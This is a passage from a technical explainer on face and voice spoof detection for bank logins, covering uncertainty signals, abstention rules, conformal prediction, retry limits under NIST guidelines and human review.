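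Little direct evidence shows how much a wrong $\rho$ hurts overall performance. Wang and colleagues simulated a system with the wrong priors and found that it performed reasonably well, but impostors and spoofs were equally likely under both the true and the assumed priors. The wrong priors therefore changed only the threshold and left $\rho$ at 0.5.

Kurnaz and colleagues trained their system under five sets of weights and tested each version under all five. When the weights counted only accepted spoofs and rejected customers, the version trained with those weights had a minimum a-DCF of 0.132, and the version trained to ignore spoofs had 0.161. When the three errors had equal weight, all five versions scored between 0.207 and 0.223. The system therefore tolerated moderately wrong weights, but the researchers chose the best threshold for each test, which a bank could not do.

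### When the detector is confidently wrong

The non-linear rule keeps a high match LLR from outweighing a low bona fide LLR, but it doesn't help when a spoof scores high on both. If a new kind of spoof gets a match LLR of 8 and a bona fide LLR of 6, as in the last row of the comparison of rules, the cascade, the sum and the non-linear rule all accept it. Assuming more spoofs hardly helps, because even if accepting a spoof cost ten times as much as rejecting a customer, the non-linear rule would reject this attempt only if the bank assumed that spoofs outnumbered genuine attempts by about 40 to 1.

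Calibrating the detector on known attacks doesn't remove the problem. Under the challenge's closed condition, Rohdin and colleagues' final system had a minimum a-DCF of 0.125 on the development set and 0.389 on the evaluation set, which included new attacks and compressed audio.

Joint training did not lower the error rate for every attack. For A17, a system that clones a voice without being trained on it, the equal error rate fell from 7.5% with separate training to 2.0% with joint training. For A28, another system of this type, it rose from 23.5% to 24.2%.

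## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and declining to decide

A login system can also abstain, asking for a new picture, another factor or a human decision instead of accepting or rejecting the customer. To use this option well, the bank needs a signal of which decisions are likely to be wrong. The common signals work best when the attack detector's output is already uncertain, and much less well when it accepts a mask with high confidence.

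### Signals from the classifier's output

The simplest signal is the maximum softmax probability:

$$s(x)=\max_k p_k(x)$$

The system abstains when the highest class probability is low. In a two-class attack detector, this probability is the confidence in the decision, so it is high even when the detector is confidently wrong. A mask with a bona fide score of 0.99 gets the same value as a clear picture of a customer. Even so, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe this measure as highly competitive with more elaborate ones.

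The energy score is among the alternatives that Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, list. It uses the logits $f_k(x)$ directly:

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

High energy suggests an unfamiliar input. Logits of −8 and −13 give the same softmax output as logits of 13 and 8, but the first pair has an energy of 8.0 and the second has an energy of −13.0. The energy score can still fail far from the training data, because if any logit in a piecewise affine network grows without limit, the energy falls without limit and the input looks more and more familiar. For a detector with a single logit $z$, the energy is $-\log(1+e^z)$, which adds no information to the bona fide score.

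Ensemble disagreement requires several copies of the detector with different random starts. If copy $m$ gives a bona fide probability $p^{(m)}$ and the average is $\bar p$, one measure of disagreement is

$$v(x)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(p^{(m)}(x)-\bar p(x)\bigr)^2$$

Three copies of a model that output 0.01, 0.50 and 0.99 have the same average as three that all output 0.50, but the variance of their scores is 0.16 instead of 0. The variance can help distinguish an unfamiliar sample from a borderline one. But if every copy has learned to look only for paper texture and screen patterns, they will all accept a silicone mask with similar scores.

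An evidential detector replaces the softmax with a function that gives each class a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$. These amounts define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible class probabilities. With $K$ classes,

$$\alpha_k=e_k+1,\qquad S=\sum_k\alpha_k,\qquad p_k=\frac{\alpha_k}{S},\qquad u=\frac{K}{S}$$

where $u$ is the uncertainty. It is 1 when there is no evidence and falls towards 0 as evidence accumulates for any class.

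| Evidence for bona fide | Evidence for spoof | Bona fide probability | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 49 | 49 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 98 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The first two rows show that $u$ adds a distinction between a lack of evidence and conflicting evidence. However, it can't identify a high score as unreliable. Every $\alpha_k$ is at least 1, so with two classes the less probable class has a probability of at least $1/S$, or $u/2$. If the detector gives a mask a bona fide probability of 0.99, $u$ can't be above 0.02. The evidence also comes from an ordinary network, so it can grow without limit far from the training data.

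Researchers disagree about what $u$ measures. *Trusted Fake Audio Detection Based on Dirichlet Distribution* (Ding, Xue and colleagues, 2025) says that it captures aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noisy or ambiguous recordings. *Uncertainty-Aware Deepfake Detection via Multi-View Structural Learning* (Farooq, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula but calls the result epistemic uncertainty.

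Ding and colleagues converted three speech detectors into evidential ones. For AASIST, the calibration error, measured over bins with equal numbers of samples, fell from 0.371 to 0.019 on ASVspoof 2019 and from 0.032 to 0.006 on the deepfake part of ASVspoof 2021. This comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because the researchers had only rescaled the original detectors' scores to run from 0 to 1. Fitting a calibration function to those scores might have achieved much of the same gain. Accuracy fell when $u$ rose, as abstention requires. But the evidential AASIST still detected deepfakes poorly on the 2021 recordings, with an equal error rate (EER) of 19.9% despite its low calibration error.

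### Distance from the training data

The Mahalanobis distance ignores the logits and measures how unusual a sample's features are. If $\phi(x)$ is the feature vector, $\mu_c$ is the average for class $c$ and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training features, the score is

$$s(x)=-\min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

Suppose living faces vary with a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and distance from the average is measured in standard deviations. A sample 2 units from the average in the first direction has a squared distance of 4. A sample only 0.5 units away in the second direction has a squared distance of 25 and is therefore more unusual.

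A score based on Mahalanobis distance falls as features move away from the training data, so it avoids the growing confidence of a softmax. But it still depends on the features that the classifier learned. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network had not needed to learn the features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUC of only 0.537, where guessing gives 0.5.

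Features that help detect unfamiliar inputs can still be hard to use. In networks trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues improved the AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average by keeping only the feature directions that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images. But they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to find these directions, and directions chosen for one collection could make detection worse on another.

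### How CA-FAS rates unfamiliar masks

*Confidence Aware Learning for Reliable Face Anti-spoofing* (Long, Zhang and Shan, 2024) describes an attack detector called CA-FAS. It models living faces, printed photos and replayed videos as three bell-shaped distributions over 512 features. Training pulls each sample's features towards the distribution for its own category and pushes them away from the nearest other one. The confidence in a new sample is the negative of its squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest distribution. If the confidence falls below a cut-off, the system raises an alert instead of deciding.

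Long and colleagues trained CA-FAS on four datasets that contain only print and replay attacks, then tested it on four others. The model generally gave masks lower confidence than prints and replays. It did so even within a single dataset, WMCA, so differences in cameras and backgrounds between datasets can't fully explain the gap. Paper masks, which are cut out of printed faces, got slightly higher confidence than other masks, which makes sense because they resemble the prints in the training data.

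The table shows the half total error rate after the system rejected the least confident samples. The softmax rows come from an ordinary two-class network that uses its larger softmax output as confidence.

| Test set | Confidence | None rejected | 30% rejected | 50% rejected | 70% rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HKBU-MARs (only masks) | CA-FAS | 23.8% | 18.7% | 15.6% | 14.5% |
| HKBU-MARs | softmax | 22.8% | 16.5% | 12.5% | 9.8% |
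| ROSE-Youtu (prints, replays, paper masks) | CA-FAS | 14.9% | 8.9% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| ROSE-Youtu | softmax | 13.9% | 14.0% | 12.3% | 7.6% |
| SiW (prints, replays) | CA-FAS | 7.8% | 6.4% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| SiW | softmax | 8.1% | 12.9% | 10.9% | 6.5% |
| WMCA (prints, replays, masks) | CA-FAS | 18.0% | 16.9% | 13.1% | 4.7% |
| WMCA | softmax | 23.4% | 24.2% | 25.7% | 10.5% |
| Average | CA-FAS | 16.1% | 12.7% | 8.8% | 5.4% |
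| Average | softmax | 17.1% | 16.9% | 15.4% | 8.6% |

CA-FAS improved on every dataset as it rejected more samples, while the softmax network sometimes got worse. But on HKBU-MARs, where every spoof is a mask, CA-FAS still had an error of 14.5% after rejecting 70% of the samples, and the softmax network did better at every rejection rate. Although CA-FAS had lower average confidence on masks, many evidently still scored above the cut-off. Its clearest gains were on samples with new cameras, lighting and backgrounds.

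A bank could hardly turn away half of its customers to achieve those gains. Long and colleagues also set each cut-off from the scores of the whole test set, because some collections differed so much from the training data that a constant cut-off might have rejected everything. A bank can't do this in advance, so an app update that changed the camera settings could cause a large number of abstentions.

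The results depended heavily on how the researchers grouped the training data. With a single distribution for all training samples, rejecting 70% of the test samples raised the average error from 16.4% to 27.5%. With one distribution for living faces and one for all spoofs, the error fell to 5.2% on the mask dataset HKBU-MARs but rose from 13.0% to 25.6% on ROSE-Youtu. A bank that didn't know which attack to expect would have had no basis for choosing the version that worked better on masks.

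### Why no detector recognises everything unfamiliar

Suppose 10% of customers' pictures fall in a region $A$ of the feature space, and half of all future samples will be unfamiliar. If the unfamiliar samples all fall outside the regions that customers occupy, the best detector accepts everything in $A$, and rejecting $A$ causes errors on 5% of all samples. If the unfamiliar samples all fall inside $A$, accepting $A$ causes errors on 50% of samples and rejecting it causes errors on only 5%. The training data contain only customers' pictures and are the same in both cases, so no training method can determine from them which detector is better, however many customers they include.

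Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that when familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap, no algorithm trained only on familiar data approaches the best possible detector for every pair of distributions. In some settings, this remains true even without overlap. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) turns several of these negative results into positive ones by using a weaker definition of learning, but perfect detection still isn't possible in general when the two kinds of input overlap.

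Unfamiliar inputs can be detected under suitable assumptions about what the system may receive. Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable for images when the unfamiliar ones clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style. A good spoof violates this assumption because it is designed to resemble a genuine sample. Fang and colleagues conclude that no single algorithm should be expected to work in all settings.

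Practical methods also make such assumptions, often without stating them. CA-FAS assumes that new attacks will land far from its three distributions. *Detection and Continual Learning of Novel Face Presentation Attacks* (Rostami, Spinoulas and colleagues, 2021) gives an attack detector a third class for samples outside the training data, and trains that class on artificial feature vectors generated around the edges of the bona fide and spoof clusters. The detector can then catch a new attack that lands in those areas, and the system can store and learn from it. A mask whose features lie in the middle of the bona fide cluster would still pass.

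Li and colleagues go further and argue that using a classifier trained on familiar data to detect unfamiliar data is fundamentally flawed. They find that larger models, ensembles and training with unrelated images don't fix the problem. Their objection that softmax confidence doesn't distinguish ambiguous samples from unfamiliar ones matters little to a bank that abstains on both. Their other objection, that an unfamiliar sample can get a confident wrong answer, applies fully to spoofs. The CA-FAS results are compatible with both views, since the method removed many errors on average but left many masks undetected.

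### Chow's rule

Once the bank has a probability, it can compare the cost of deciding with the cost of abstaining. Let a wrong decision cost 1 and an abstention cost $d$. If the more probable class has probability $p_{\max}$, deciding has an expected cost of $1-p_{\max}$. The bank should therefore abstain when

$$p_{\max}<1-d$$

This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow studied for machines that read printed characters. If a new picture costs a tenth as much as a wrong decision, the bank should abstain when confidence is below 0.9. With two classes, $p_{\max}$ is never below 0.5, so abstaining is never worthwhile if it costs more than half as much as an error.

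When errors have different costs, comparing the expected cost of each option gives two cut-offs. Suppose accepting a spoof costs 10, rejecting a customer costs 1 and abstaining costs 0.2. The bank should accept when the bona fide probability is above 0.98, reject when it is below 0.2 and abstain in between.

Both versions of the rule need calibrated probabilities. If 10% of the samples that score just above 0.98 are spoofs, accepting one has an expected loss of 1, five times the loss from abstaining. The rule cannot correct this error because it uses only the stated probability.

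A bank can also choose the cut-off from the share of attempts it wants to decide, called the coverage. *AMECxSV* (2026), a paper on speaker verification across languages, uses the larger of $p$ and $1-p$ as confidence. To decide 90% of comparisons with this method, a bank would set the cut-off at the confidence that 90% of the validation comparisons reach. This limits abstentions when conditions resemble those of the validation data, but the actual coverage can change if the recordings differ. Chow's rule instead fixes the penalty for an abstention and lets the number of abstentions vary.

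### Risk and coverage

A risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate among the decided samples, the risk, changes as the system decides more of them. Take 100 samples that a detector would accept at a threshold of 0.5:

- 2 silicone masks with a bona fide score of 0.995
- 80 clear pictures of customers with a score of 0.99
- 15 dark pictures of customers with a score of 0.80
- 3 printed photos with a score of 0.70

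| Abstain below | Coverage | Risk | Spoofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 5.0% | 5 |
| 0.75 | 97% | 2.1% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 82% | 2.4% | 2 |
| 0.992 | 2% | 100% | 2 |

A cut-off of 0.75 removes the printed photos. Raising it to 0.90 inconveniences 15 customers without stopping either mask, so the risk goes up slightly. Both masks pass at every cut-off that accepts at least one customer.

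The area under the curve (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. It is 0.094 for these samples. An ideal ranking would put all five spoofs last and have an area of 0.0015, so the excess area (E-AURC) is about 0.093. Abstaining on randomly chosen samples would give an area of about 0.05, so this detector's confidence ranks the samples worse than chance overall, even though one cut-off more than halves the risk.

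Erlygin and Zaytsev use a related measure for systems that ask for a new photo when uncertainty is high. Their prediction rejection ratio is 1 for an ideal ranking and 0 for a random one. The error rates in this example give a ratio of about −0.91. A single average may not show where the problem lies, so a bank would also want to know how many spoofs remain at its own cut-off.

### DISCERN's results

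Farooq and colleagues designed their detector, DISCERN, to lower its confidence when different kinds of evidence conflict. It has three branches. The first uses CLIP, a large pretrained image model, to extract general visual features. The second checks whether facial attributes fit together, such as whether a smile matches the movement of the mouth. The third compares how facial and image-noise measurements depend on one another in real and fake faces.

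Each branch produces evidence for "real" and "fake". If $d$ is the average disagreement between the branches, training adds the loss

$$-d\log u-(1-d)\log(1-u)$$

which is lowest when the uncertainty $u$ equals $d$. Because confidence can't exceed $1-u/2$, this also limits the confidence. If the branches disagree enough to raise $u$ to 0.5, the detector can be at most 75% confident.

Farooq and colleagues trained DISCERN on FaceForensics++, a collection of face swaps and other manipulated videos, and tested it on five other collections. DISCERN had the lowest E-AURC on all five and the lowest ECE on four. On Celeb-DF-v2, its ECE was 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the best of the five competing detectors, and its E-AURC was 0.0142, compared with 0.0211. When DISCERN abstained on 10% of the samples, its AUC rose from 95.7% to 97.9%. When GenD, a competing detector, abstained based on softmax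 confidence, its AUC rose only from 95.1% to 95.8%.

The measure closest to a bank's problem is the rate of wrong predictions made with confidence above 0.9. On Celeb-DF-v2, this rate was 0.0212 for the visual branch with a softmax and 0.0019 for the complete system. Part of this improvement must come from better discrimination, because the AUC also rose from 91.6% to 95.7%. Replacing the softmax with an evidential output lowered the AUC slightly according to the paper's text but raised it slightly according to its table, so the contribution of that step is unclear.

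The developers ran these tests themselves, on digitally altered videos rather than masks or printed photos. The results show that abstention can work on manipulations from outside the training collection, but the method depends on at least one branch detecting a problem. If all three branches score a fake as real, their disagreement is small and the training loss pushes the uncertainty down.

### Conformal prediction

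Conformal prediction gives a guarantee without assuming that the probabilities are calibrated. Instead of a single class, it returns a set of plausible classes. For each of $n$ labelled calibration samples, the developer calculates $a_i=1-p_{y_i}(x_i)$, which is large when the model gave the correct class a low probability. The developer then sorts these values and takes the one at position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the cut-off $q$. For a new sample, the set is

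$$C(x)=\{y:\;1-p_y(x)\le q\}$$

With 99 calibration samples and $\alpha=0.05$, $q$ is the 95th smallest value. If $q$ is 0.6, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.4. A bona fide score of 0.9 gives the set {bona fide}, so the system can accept. A score of 0.5 gives both classes, so the system abstains.

*Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management* (2025) sets out the standard proof that

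$$P\bigl(Y\in C(X)\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha$$

when the calibration samples and the new sample come independently from the same distribution. A weaker condition, exchangeability, is enough. It means that every ordering of the samples is equally likely. The new sample's value of $a$ is then equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ values, so the chance that it falls within the first 95 of 100 places is at least 95%.

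The guarantee covers all attempts together. If a system with $\alpha=0.05$ returns a single class for only 20% of attempts, all its errors could be among them, making a quarter of those decisions wrong. If 1% of attempts are spoofs, the sets could also leave out the correct class for every spoof and still meet the 95% guarantee.

*Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) addresses this problem in checking whether face photos meet the international rules for travel documents. It calculates a separate cut-off for each class, which guarantees coverage within that class. The paper examines the trade-off among coverage of faulty photos, classification performance and the number of retakes. It also cites work by Fatima and Ahmed that uses conformal prediction to keep the right person in the candidate list during face searches.

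Class-specific guarantees need enough samples of each class. For a useful cut-off, the number of samples $n$ from a class must be at least $1/\alpha-1$, so a 99% guarantee for spoofs takes at least 99 spoofs. A limit of one false match in 10,000 would take at least 9,999 exchangeable impostor comparisons. This is harder than collecting 9,999 pairs, because pairs that share a person are not independent, and the relevant unit is the identity. *Identities, Not Pairs* (2026) addresses how to control false acceptances in verification with embeddings.

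An attacker breaks exchangeability by choosing the input. Suppose the calibration spoofs are all printed photos, and the prediction set includes "spoof" whenever its probability is at least 0.4. An attacker who tries several masks and finds one with a spoof probability of 0.01 gets the set {bona fide}. The cut-off is valid for the printed photos, but there is no guarantee that it works for the mask. A class-specific guarantee for customers can still hold during the attack, because the attacker doesn't choose their pictures, though it may fail if customers buy new phones.

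### The arithmetic of another try

After an abstention, the easiest step is to ask for another picture. Suppose a bank customer has an 85% chance of acceptance on each try, a 13% chance of an "unsure" result and a 2% chance of rejection. If only an "unsure" result leads to another try and the tries are independent, her chance of eventual acceptance is $0.85/(1-0.13)$, or 98%. A spoof with a 2% chance of acceptance, 28% of "unsure" and 70% of rejection has a 2.8% chance of eventual acceptance. If the bank also allows retries after rejections, up to ten tries in total, the spoof's chance rises to 18%.

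If each of $n$ independent attempts has probability $p$ of being wrongly accepted, the probability that at least one is accepted is $1-(1-p)^n$. The table applies this formula to the limits on false matches and accepted spoofs in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*.

| Attempts | Ordinary impostor, 1 in 10,000 per attempt | Spoof, 7% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 7% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 30% |
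| 10 | 0.10% | 52% |
| 50 | 0.50% | 97% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 99.9% |

Real attempts are not independent. If 7% of spoofs always pass and the rest never do, repeating each attack leaves the pass rate at 7%. An attacker who changes the angle or lighting after each failure will probably succeed more often. Dependence between attempts also hurts customers, since a second picture taken in the same dark room may be no better than the first.

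SP 800-63B-4, the relevant part of the guidelines, allows five consecutive failed attempts, or ten if the system has an attack detector that meets the requirements. After that, the system must wait at least 30 seconds before each new attempt. After 50 failures, or 100 with an attack detector, it must disable biometric login and offer another factor if one is already available. For a face system, the required waits between the tenth and the hundredth attempt add up to only 45 minutes. BIO iTC, a technical group that works on security requirements for biometric products, commented on an earlier draft that 50 attempts without attack detection seemed very high for a system close to the weakest permitted false match rate (FMR). The final version kept the limit but lets agencies set lower ones.

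These limits matter less if the attacker doesn't have the customer's device, because NIST permits biometrics only in combination with a physical authenticator, such as her phone. A relative who can borrow the phone has more chances, because the guidelines recommend resetting the count of failed attempts after a successful login. An ordinary impostor who made nine tries a week for a year, with the count reset each time the customer logged in, would have a 4.6% chance of at least one false match.

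The limits apply to failed attempts, so the bank has to decide whether an abstention counts as one. If it doesn't, an attacker can keep adjusting a mask for as long as the system returns "unsure". Counting abstentions means that customers with poor cameras reach the limit sooner.

### Other factors and human reviewers

NIST requires a non-biometric alternative for every customer. This prevents a failed face check from locking someone out, but attackers can also exploit it. A thief who has the phone and has seen the customer type her PIN could cover part of the camera until the system abstains, then enter the PIN. Abstaining therefore adds security only if the next step is hard for the same attacker.

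Long and colleagues recommend sending low-confidence samples to a human reviewer, and Ding and colleagues suggest the same for recordings. Neither group tested how well reviewers would do, and the evidence from related tasks is mixed. In the experiment with identical twins that Zang and colleagues describe, people averaged 93% accuracy on large frontal photos, but a reviewer at a bank would often get blurred or badly lit photos. For AI-generated portraits, leading models "have overtaken young adults", according to the title of the 2026 comparison, so human review may not help much against synthetic faces.

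Even an accurate reviewer can catch only the spoofs that the detector defers. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 login attempts, 100 of them spoofs. The detector rejects 30 spoofs, defers 40 to reviewers and confidently accepts 30. It also defers 5% of the genuine attempts, which is 4,995. Reviewers who are right 93% of the time would stop about 37 of the 40 deferred spoofs and wrongly reject about 350 of the genuine attempts. About 33 spoofs would get through, including the 30 that the detector accepted without review.

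### Who has to try again

Direct measurements of which customers biometric systems defer most often are hard to find, but the CA-FAS tests give some indication. Low-confidence images often had strong light from one side, unusual backgrounds or tilted faces. On some collections, including WMCA, living faces had lower confidence than spoofs. In such conditions, a system that abstains when confidence is low would defer honest users more often than attackers.

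Deferral rates can differ between groups even when the probabilities are calibrated within each one. In the earlier example, groups A and B have similar genuine scores, but impostor scores are higher in B. If the bank abstains below a confidence of 0.9, it defers 7% of genuine customers in group A and 21% in group B. If deferrals were independent, 0.5% of genuine customers in A and 4.3% in B would be deferred twice in a row.

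NIST's requirements don't rule out such a difference. The FMR limit applies to every demographic group, but the recommended limit on false rejections has no such condition, and the section on biometrics sets no limit on deferrals. NIST also requires a fixed threshold because it considers changing the threshold for each group infeasible. A bank could meet the false match limit for everyone and still ask some groups to try again three times as often as others. To detect this, the bank would have to record abstentions and completed logins separately for each group, including customers who gave up before reaching the alternative.
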